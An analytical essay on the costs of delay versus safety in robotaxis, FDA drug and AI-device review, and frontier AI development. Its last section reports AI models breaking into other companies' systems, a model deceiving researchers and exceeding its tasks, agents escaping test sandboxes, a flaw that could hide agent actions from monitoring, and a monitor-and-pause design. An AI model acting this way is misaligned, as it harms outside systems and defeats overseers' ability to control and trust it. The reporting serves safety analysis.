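In July 2026 Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in over 380,000 miles without supervision (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At an illustrative rate of three injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about a 32% chance of driving that far without one. In October Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article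 written with AI. At that rate, human drivers would have about nine injury crashes over that distance, so chance alone is a poor explanation for Tesla's reported zero.

However, Tesla's driverless cars keep to slow streets, where injuries are less likely. The figure also leaves out miles driven with a safety monitor on board. Tesla also isn't winning yet, since Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week.

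Baidu, the Chinese technology company, said its Apollo Go service had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025, which is roughly Waymo's scale. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, though they have since loosened the rule. Under that rule, Waymo would need 1,000 remote workers on duty instead of 70 for 3,000 cars. The rule must have been expensive, but it didn't stop Chinese firms from expanding. Without crash data comparable to the US reports, it's unclear whether Baidu expanded too fast.

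### Whether caution won

Two firms are too few to settle the question. Even if caution made no difference and exactly one firm failed, the more careful one would survive half the time. In the earlier survival example, a fast firm had a 48% chance of lasting three years, so neither outcome for Cruise would have been surprising.

Money may explain part of the result. Alphabet could keep paying for Waymo during the years it took to grow, while General Motors had to finance its car business as well as Cruise.

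Cruise's handling of the collision may have mattered more than how fast it expanded. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and a slower firm could have made the same mistake with regulators. Full disclosure might have saved the company, but the collision exposed a fault in the car, and Cruise's high crash rate suggests that it had expanded before it was ready.

Cruise's 14-month lead over Waymo in paid rides gave it no lasting hold on customers, who can switch to another taxi app in a minute, and Waymo still became the market leader. Delay matters far more in share trading, where a firm that arrives 46 microseconds late gets nothing.

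Delay can still hurt people who never use the service. If robotaxis have 80% fewer injury crashes than the three per million miles assumed for human drivers, and each robotaxi mile replaces one driven by a person, a fleet driving four million miles a week prevents about 10 injury crashes a week. Holding back a fleet of that size for a year would allow about 500 more. A year's delay at the start, when there are only a few cars, does little direct harm, but if it pushes the whole expansion back by a year, it eventually does as much harm as holding back the larger fleet for a year. The same problem arises when approval of a medicine is delayed.

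Launching too early can cause the same loss if it leads to a suspension. If launching early gains a year but risks a failure that sets the service back three years, it saves time on average only if the chance of failure is below one in three. This assumes the failure delays the whole industry, which Cruise's failure doesn't seem to have done. Just over four months after the DMV suspended Cruise, the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion into Los Angeles.

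## Medical AI and drugs: review time and later recalls

Delaying a medicine, like delaying a safer car, can kill people who never know it could have helped them. Medicine also has an unusually long record of approval speed and later harms, because US drug review sped up sharply in the 1990s and the drugs that later proved dangerous are publicly documented.

### How fees made drug review faster

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence that it is safe and effective. Under the 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug makers pay the agency fees, and in return the agency commits to deadlines. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide 90% of applications within 10 months, and the fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link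 Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of this fall, or nearly seven months per drug, to the fee laws. Most of the effect came in the first five years.

The deadlines also changed when decisions came, and approvals bunched just before the cutoff. A reviewer with ten months has little reason to finish in seven, and one who is still unsure in the tenth month is under pressure to decide anyway. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA's drug centre, said the vast majority of approvals came at or just before the deadline.

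The review hardly affects which drug maker wins a race, because every company must pass it to sell in the United States. In this respect it resembles the Market Access Rule for brokers. A slow review mainly harms patients, and drug makers as a group.

### Whether rushed drugs were less safe

A March 2008 study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared drugs approved shortly before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or had to carry a "black box" warning, the strongest warning on a US drug label.

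The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the results. Carpenter, a Harvard professor, rechecked the data and published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News reports both the original and corrected figures. The last column, calculated from the rounded percentages, compares the odds of a safety problem in the two groups.

| | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
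| Original study | 14% | 3% | about 5 |
| Corrected study | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs | about 3.4 |

Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five of the black box warnings", but said the FDA's own records were also missing many. Most of his omissions seem to have been in the comparison group, where the correction from 3% to 5% of 226 drugs adds about four or five drugs. The correction therefore weakened the result but did not remove it. At the corrected percentages, about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other had problems, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 1.5 to 8. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effect could be anywhere from modest to very large.

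Throckmorton's objection is harder to answer. The FDA says nearly all approvals come at the deadline, but Carpenter counted only 88 of 314 drugs (28%) near it, so the two sides evidently classified approvals differently. If the FDA is right, the drugs approved at other times are an unusual minority and a poor comparison group.

The cause may also be the drugs themselves rather than hurried review. Reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early, so the drugs still under review near the deadline are likely to be the difficult ones, which might cause more trouble however long the FDA took. But the comparison group includes any drugs that the agency approved late, and those were presumably difficult too.

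The dispute continued after Carpenter and other colleagues published a longer study in 2012. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli complain that the study leaves out obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result) and contains several clear errors. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also answered the first study, so neither side is neutral.

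### What the faster reviews were worth

Even if the deadlines did make drugs less safe, patients may have gained more from getting good drugs sooner than they lost. Philipson and Sun estimate that faster review raised social surplus, the total benefit to buyers and sellers, by $18 billion to $31 billion, and that reduced safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. If a year of life is valued at $100,000, the gain equals 180,000 to 310,000 years of life and the loss at most 56,000 to 166,000.

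The lowest estimate of the gain still exceeds the highest estimate of the safety cost, but only by $1.4 billion. The answer also depends on whose gains count, because social surplus includes drug makers' profits. If profits made up half of the gain, everyone else would have gained $9 billion to $15.5 billion, less than the highest estimate of the safety cost. Earlier access is also hard to value, because economists often start from what people pay for a drug, and people also paid for the drugs that turned out to be dangerous.

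Philipson and Sun could be right about the fee laws as a whole while Carpenter is right about the deadlines. The laws gave the FDA both deadlines and money for review, and the money could have shortened the queue without forcing reviewers to decide doubtful cases in the tenth month.

We can use the break-even rule to decide whether to give reviewers more time in those cases. If two more months of review removed the whole difference between 15% and 5%, each delayed drug would be ten percentage points less likely to have a severe safety problem, but patients would lose two months of its benefits. The extra time would be worthwhile only if an average safety problem did at least as much harm as the average drug does good in 20 months (2 ÷ 0.10). A drug that causes fatal heart attacks could easily do that much harm, but one that stays on sale with a new warning might not, since many patients can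 keep taking it safely.

Two more months of review would probably not remove the whole difference, though. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000 and the trials included 3,000 people, there is only a 26% chance that any of them had it. If none did, reviewers can't find it however long they read. Only larger trials or good monitoring after approval would reveal it.

### How an AI device gets onto the market

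Medical software must also pass FDA review, but usually an easier one. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI-enabled devices are in the middle one. To sell a device in that class, a manufacturer usually files a 510(k) notification, which must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technology and test performance. High-risk devices need clinical evidence of their own.

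About 1,450 AI-enabled devices have reached the market since 1995, most through the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Radiology has more of these devices than any other specialty. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI.

Relying on similarity to an existing device saves time because the manufacturer doesn't have to prove everything from scratch. This works well for a new model of a familiar thermometer, but similarity is less reassuring for software that learned from data. Two programs may both detect bleeding in brain scans with the same kind of neural network, but one may have been trained only on scans from one hospital's scanners and fail on scans from other hospitals. The 510(k) route doesn't require a manufacturer to test the device on new patients before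 selling it.

After a regulator clears medical AI software, a doctor usually still has to approve its output before it affects a patient. The American Medical Association advises that AI should not operate without oversight by a health professional. But the doctor has to know how much to trust the program. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review that found that even AI programs with strong clinical data before release "frequently" did worse in varied real-world settings.

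### Early recalls and missing tests

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records and found that 60 devices (6.3%) had been involved in 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of them. As with Waymo's cars, the maker may correct a recalled device's software without taking the device back.

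Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference because AI devices are newer on average, and a device that has been on sale for 18 months can't yet have been recalled in its fifth year. One device can also account for many recalls.

The study's estimates of time to first recall avoid both problems. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year. The rate fell to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and about 0.9% a year over the two after that. The risk therefore seems to be highest at the start, as one would expect if devices pass review with faults that show up quickly in ordinary use.

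Devices with no clinical validation in their public FDA summaries had 2.8 times the odds of recall. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew that the agency "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) followed a similar set of devices from authorisation to recall and found a weaker link.

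| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Recall risk when clinical evidence is missing | 2.8 times the odds | 1.39 times the rate |
| 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that missing evidence is associated with a higher chance of recall, but their interval is also consistent with no effect. A true figure of about 2 would fit both studies. That wouldn't prove that testing prevents recalls, because a company that tests its product on patients may be more careful about everything else. A product may also have been tested even if its summary doesn't mention it.

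If testing itself lowers the risk of a recall, whether it is worth the delay depends on how long the test takes. Suppose that 4% of tested devices are recalled. With odds 2.8 times as high, about 10.4% of untested devices would be recalled, so testing would lower the risk by 6.4 percentage points. Checking the software against a hospital's stored scans might delay the release by a month, which is worthwhile if a recall does at least as much harm as the device normally does good in 16 months. A trial that follows new patients for a year is worthwhile only if a recall does at least as much harm as the device does good in about 16 years.

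That seems to favour the quick check. Lee and colleagues found that recalled devices averaged about two recalls each whether they had been validated on stored data or in a trial, compared with 3.4 for those with no reported validation. But the calculation assumes that the device works. A trial may show that it doesn't, in which case patients lose nothing from the delay, and the waste of using the device would not have shown up in recall records.

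Lee and colleagues suggest requiring tests on new patients, or granting temporary clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Like a staged rollout, the second option lets patients have the device before all the evidence is in, but the maker can't put off the test forever.

### Why a recall is also a sign that somebody noticed

A recall happens only after someone has found a fault. Suppose two programs have the same fault, which causes an obvious error once in every 100,000 scans. The first program reads a million scans a year, so it makes the error about ten times in its first year, and somebody will probably report it. The second reads 10,000 scans a year and makes the error about once in ten years. The second program would look safer in the recall records, although a patient faces the same risk from both.

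This may explain why, in Lee and colleagues' study, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Their devices had 5.9 times the odds of recall. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch too soon, which would fit the critics' picture of a race. But if public companies sell to more hospitals, faults in their devices would be found more often. The study didn't adjust for how much hospitals used each device, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

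Ren and colleagues found that devices flagged by a tool that searches for safety reports had about four times the recall rate of other devices, though the uncertainty interval ranged from almost no difference to 13 times the rate. Recalls follow reports, so a device that nobody reports on is unlikely to be recalled. But bad devices also generate more reports, so part of the difference must reflect real failures.

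Some faults never enter the records. A maker can fix an error in a routine software update without calling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues couldn't count these fixes. A tumour that the software missed may look like a radiologist's mistake. Drug warnings also miss some problems, since a rare side effect is harder to spot in a drug that few people take.

A low recall rate after a fast review is weak evidence that the review was good enough. A hospital could get better evidence by having specialists recheck a random sample of an AI program's results each month, including the scans it marked as normal.

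### Approving updates before anyone has written them

The FDA's system is built for devices that change little once they are on sale. The agency generally wants a new submission for any significant change. This suits a hip implant, but a developer may want to retrain an AI model every few months. If the developer updated it twice a year and each review took five months, hospitals would always be using a version at least five months old.

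A predetermined change control plan is a way around this. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA approves them along with the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for how the maker will develop and test each change, including the results it must achieve.
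3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will limit the risks.

The maker can then release any update that fits the description and passes the tests in the protocol, without asking again. The FDA illustrates where the limits lie with hypothetical devices:

| Device | The plan covers | The plan doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and detects real emergencies about as well as before | A claim that the software can now predict instability before it starts |
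| Software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for a doctor | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | Heat-sensing cameras, or a version that patients use by themselves |

An update can improve a device and still fall outside the plan. In the FDA's monitor example, the retrained model predicts an emergency before it starts, which would be more useful than detecting it, and loses no accuracy at detection. But the plan contained no method for testing predictions, so nobody had agreed on what would count as success. The maker also has to follow the agreed method. In another FDA example, a planned update to ventilator software falls outside the plan because the maker tested it against a different standard from the one it had promised to use.

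The maker of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the old one, both for finding the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets, and the maker had to check that the program did not perform meaningfully worse than before for any subgroup of patients.

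Under this approach, a human approves the rules once, and the maker then tests each update itself instead of waiting for another approval. This removes most of the delay, but like CrowdStrike's validator, the protocol can catch only the problems its designers thought to test for. The FDA therefore recommends that makers consider how they will monitor an update and whether they can return devices to the previous version. Reverting would not undo the harm to a patient whose diagnosis the update had missed.

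### Few makers use the plans so far

Of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and suspect that makers face barriers not yet identified (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). If slow approval of updates were these firms' main worry, more of them would probably use these plans, which are a legal way to avoid it.

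There are some innocent explanations. A plan adds work to the first application, when a company most wants to start selling its product, and it helps only if the company can predict what it will want to change. Some changes are too small to need a new submission anyway. The FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, and use seems to be growing. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025.

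Meanwhile, the FDA has kept the original review requirement. It recently refused a petition to exempt software that flags suspicious areas on scans from 510(k) review. The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement for updates. It requires a new assessment after a substantial change unless the maker defined the change in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

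Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the American plans are. Eglovitch reports that 72% of them disclosed all four elements that Dabek and colleagues looked for: the changes, the protocol, the risk assessment and how the maker will tell users. But the public summaries for radiology devices left out continuous monitoring and how far performance could fall before the maker had to retrain the model, though the confidential applications may contain more.

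Monitoring matters because a program can become less accurate without any update. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating older patients, software that passed every test may begin to miss things. An approval gate won't stop this because nobody has proposed a change. Congress has asked the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after hospitals start using them.

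## Frontier AI models: what release delays and training pauses cost

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, don't need a regulator's clearance in the United States, unlike medical devices, which need it before hospitals can buy them. Each developer decides when its model is safe enough to train further or sell, knowing that rivals are building similar models and may respond if it slows down.

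### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models rivals that respond to each other, whereas the break-even rule assumed that a rival's behaviour stays fixed. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

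Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, e is 0.5, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by 0.05 and would like a safety of 0.8. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety just below 0.75, which gives it an expected payoff of about 0.75. Staying behind would give it only 0.40 (0.8 × 0.5), so it overtakes. The leader then cuts its safety to get back in front, and the two keep undercutting each other until the leader's safety is down to 0.1. The follower would now need a safety below 0.05 to win, which would give it an expected payoff below 0.05. Staying behind gives it 0.05 (0.1 × 0.5), so it stays behind and the leader wins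 with a 90% chance of disaster.

If the leader is ahead by 0.4, it can keep its safety at 0.8. The follower would have to drop below 0.4 to win, and it already gets 0.4 by staying behind. In general, the follower has no reason to overtake as long as

leader's safety ≤ lead / e

With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 or more therefore allows complete safety.

The danger also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and e is still 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

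| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, extra teams add danger because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead has less to gain from cutting safety by a given amount, so ignorance reduces the danger. But in this example, secrecy between teams that know their own strength increases the danger. AI developers publish test scores when they release a model, which puts them closer to the bottom row.

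The model's units are invented, so its comparisons are more informative than its percentages. It also assumes a single race with one winner, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, OpenAI released three GPT-6 models in September 2026 alone, and its agents had already done harm during testing in July.

### Going slowly while the risk is unknown

Even without a race, it may make sense to hold back a technology whose risks are still unclear. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that raises productivity but may turn out to cause serious harm, and some of its users may be unable to switch back to the old one. They find that society should adopt it gradually, because it can always speed up adoption later but can't always reverse it. If the possible harm grows with the technology's power, faster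 progress can even justify slower adoption. Firms tend to adopt too quickly when other people bear some of the harm.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 50% chance of revealing itself each year. After a year without trouble, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 11%, and after two years to 6%. Whether two years of caution are worth it depends on the benefits people lose in the meantime. Developers can also learn faster by looking for faults, as OpenAI did during part of its 2026 pauses.

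### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI stopped some of its training and tightened security in response. It also began a wider review of its agents' activity and has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

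The July breach was followed by several delays:

| What the developer held back | When (2026) | Stated reason or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July breach | To secure its research systems and expand monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To gather more evidence that its safeguards worked |
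| OpenAI: parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra | From 7 August; release began 3 September | The model might have critical hacking abilities |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks, announced 31 August | To improve alignment and security |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
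| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Due in October; cancelled in late September | The model exceeded its authority in tests |

None of these stopped all work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that smaller training runs and evaluations continued in August while the largest run was on hold. Some work on Astra stayed paused longer because OpenAI had to move it to more secure systems and moved safety research first. The company says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total.

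The delay to Astra followed a policy OpenAI had already written, its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra's hacking skills had reached the highest level. The framework then required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

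By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached that level but was safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and attackers will look for requests it didn't think of. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, although it regards selling AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

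Anthropic's pause is less well documented. The company published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after its models accessed outsiders' systems during tests.

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the problems before resuming training.

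That is better evidence for a pause than a general claim that more time makes research safer. But the agents could have looked for the same flaws while training continued, so the only benefit of stopping was to prevent harm that a model might have done before OpenAI fixed them. In a pilot review earlier in the year, outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

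OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a safety gate can also protect sales. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without human help, but that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Businesses have good reason to avoid an agent that does this, however capable it is. Fixing this fault may therefore have made the next product more competitive, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that every precaution reduces speed.

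OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. This is the seller's own claim about a single benchmark, but it doesn't suggest that cancelling one release had left OpenAI far behind.

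### A monitor that can stop training

OpenAI also introduced permanent monitoring, which now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (roughly a piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any recorded reasoning.

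OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a problem. If the system flags that the model may have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work, whereas under an ordinary human veto, work continues if the supervisor is unsure.

The whole process could take an hour, which is a long time when an agent is already attacking another company. Microsoft's automatic containment took about two minutes in the QNET case. Monitoring therefore limits the harm from an escape, but preventing one still requires strong isolation.

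OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's inference (running the model to produce output) takes about 20% as much computing power as the inference itself. If both share a fixed amount of computing power, monitoring reduces the work done by about 17% (1/1.2 ≈ 0.83). Over a year, that equals a two-month pause in the monitored work.

By this measure, permanent monitoring is a much larger burden than a single two-week pause. But it covers only some of OpenAI's work, and more computing power doesn't produce proportionally more progress, so it slows the company as a whole by less than 17%. OpenAI may also find ways to monitor that use less computing power.

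### How much progress two weeks buys

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts recent progress at about 15 points a year. At that rate, the delays come to:

| Delay | Days | Points of progress |
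|---|---|---|
| September training pause | 11 | 0.5 |
| August training pause | 14 | 0.6 |
| Astra, from OpenAI's warning to the start of release | 27 | 1.1 |
| From the planned release of GPT-6.1 (October) to GPT-6.2 | 17–47 | 0.7–1.9 |

These figures are probably too high, because they are correct only if a delay stopped all progress and OpenAI never caught up. Staff could work on other projects during a delay, and GPT-6.2 may have been better than GPT-6.1 would have been. The delays also overlapped, so adding them together would count some of the time twice.

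If a developer typically has the best model for seven weeks before a rival overtakes it, a two-week delay could shorten that lead by 29%. That may matter a good deal to customers who pick the best available model for each job. It matters less to a company that has built its software around one supplier and would need weeks to switch.

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what a delay costs. It rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that growth rate, falling two weeks behind would lower quarterly revenue by about 6%, or about $1 billion for Anthropic. The loss would recur each quarter until the company caught up or its growth slowed.

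A training pause could also waste money on idle computers. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion that quarter on computing power under short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Two weeks of that spending is about $770 million. A pause would waste less than that, because a developer can use many of the same machines to serve customers or run safety tests.

A two-week pause that costs $1 billion breaks even if it cuts the chance of a $20 billion loss by five percentage points. That large a reduction seems hard to achieve with a routine pause, but much easier just after a company's agents have broken into other firms. Much of the loss may also fall on those firms, in which case a developer that counts only its own losses will undervalue the pause.

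### What changes if the race has a finish line

These estimates assume that a developer that falls behind can recover. Delay could cost far more if one developer gains a permanent advantage. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a permanent advantage were worth that much and a two-week delay reduced OpenAI's chance of gaining it by one percentage point, the expected cost of the delay would be $12.5 billion.

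Developers have some reason to think this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He interprets the company's share-sale filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In the amended filing, Anthropic says it may "imminently" reach the threshold in its own policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger additional safety rules.

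When progress is faster, a pause of the same length leaves a developer further behind in capability. If the index rose four times as fast, a rival two weeks ahead would lead by 2.3 points instead of 0.6.

But faster progress also makes errors more dangerous and leaves less time to find them. Anthropic acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If a team takes four weeks to evaluate each model and gets a new one every three weeks, its backlog keeps growing.

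The size of the prize matters less if a disaster would destroy it. In the two-team example with a lead of 0.05, the winner has a 10% chance of avoiding disaster, so a trillion-dollar prize would be worth $100 billion on average. Keeping safety at 0.8 would raise that to $800 billion, but competition from the other team prevents it.

### Why revenue doesn't settle the question

OpenAI's reported revenue rose sharply after the August pause. The Business Times reported on 13 August that OpenAI's annual run rate, the yearly revenue it would earn at its current pace, had passed $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they give no sign that the pause drove customers away. Astra launched between the two reports, so demand for the new model may explain most of the increase.

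Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company's pause could have contributed, but probably explains little of the slowdown. At the second quarter's rate, revenue would have grown by 47% in less than six weeks, so to explain the whole slowdown, the pause would have had to set the entire business back by more than seven of the quarter's 13 weeks. But the pause affected only some training environments and evaluations.

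Other explanations are more plausible. Growth of 144% a quarter was unlikely to last. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had become less attractive relative to its rivals', and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

The operating loss isn't good evidence against pauses either. Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit to a $567 million loss in the third quarter, but the loss included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation programme. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

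A clean comparison would need one developer that paused and a similar one that didn't, but both companies paused only part of their work, within weeks of each other. The effect on sales may also take months to appear, because models being trained in August don't earn revenue until they are released. Anthropic's figures come from an official filing, although its accounts for the quarter are unaudited, while OpenAI's come only from press reports.

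Investors may have responded to a cost of the pauses that didn't show up in revenue. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and by November the figure was $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had also postponed its stock market listing until 2027. A $150 billion fall would be much larger than the other costs estimated here, but Bloomberg doesn't attribute it to the pauses, and the September figure was only what OpenAI reportedly hoped to get.

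### Pausing alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the leader's rule in the race model, where only a large lead allows caution. If a careful developer stops and a reckless one takes its place, the world may be no safer.

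But the model also supports an unconditional pledge, which Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss. If the leader in the earlier example, where the two teams are separated by 0.05, commits to a safety level of 0.8 whatever happens, the follower needs to drop only just below 0.75 to win. The chance of disaster is then about 25% instead of 90%. The leader loses the race, but its expected payoff is about 0.375 (0.75 × 0.5), compared with 0.1 if it had cut its safety and won.

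The pledge works here because the follower no longer has anyone to undercut. It fails if a third team is close behind the follower, because those two will race each other. It also fails if the leader would rather accept a high risk of disaster than lose. Several companies are near the frontier, so the case for Anthropic's change of policy is stronger than the two-team example suggests. But dropping the pledge also removes a reason for rivals to believe that Anthropic won't undercut them.

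Both companies paused some work in August without requiring their rivals to do the same. A large developer with popular products on sale seems able to withstand a pause of a few weeks. That is weak evidence about a six-month pause, which would set a developer back about 7.5 points on Epoch's index at the current pace and give customers plenty of time to switch.

### Pausing together

By September, the heads of both companies were calling for broader measures. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

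Neither promised to slow down for long while others kept going. Mowshowitz notes that, in its filing, Anthropic considers the rest of the plan worthwhile only if the whole industry takes part. A sceptic might say that this condition lets a company support caution without giving anything up. But one would also expect it from a company that would accept a slower race and still doesn't want to lose.

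If a two-week pause bound every developer, as the US order checks bind every broker, none would lose its place. Users would wait two more weeks for better models, and the industry would waste some computing power. In August, the AI Futures Project, a research group, published tentative proposals for pacing US developers by law.

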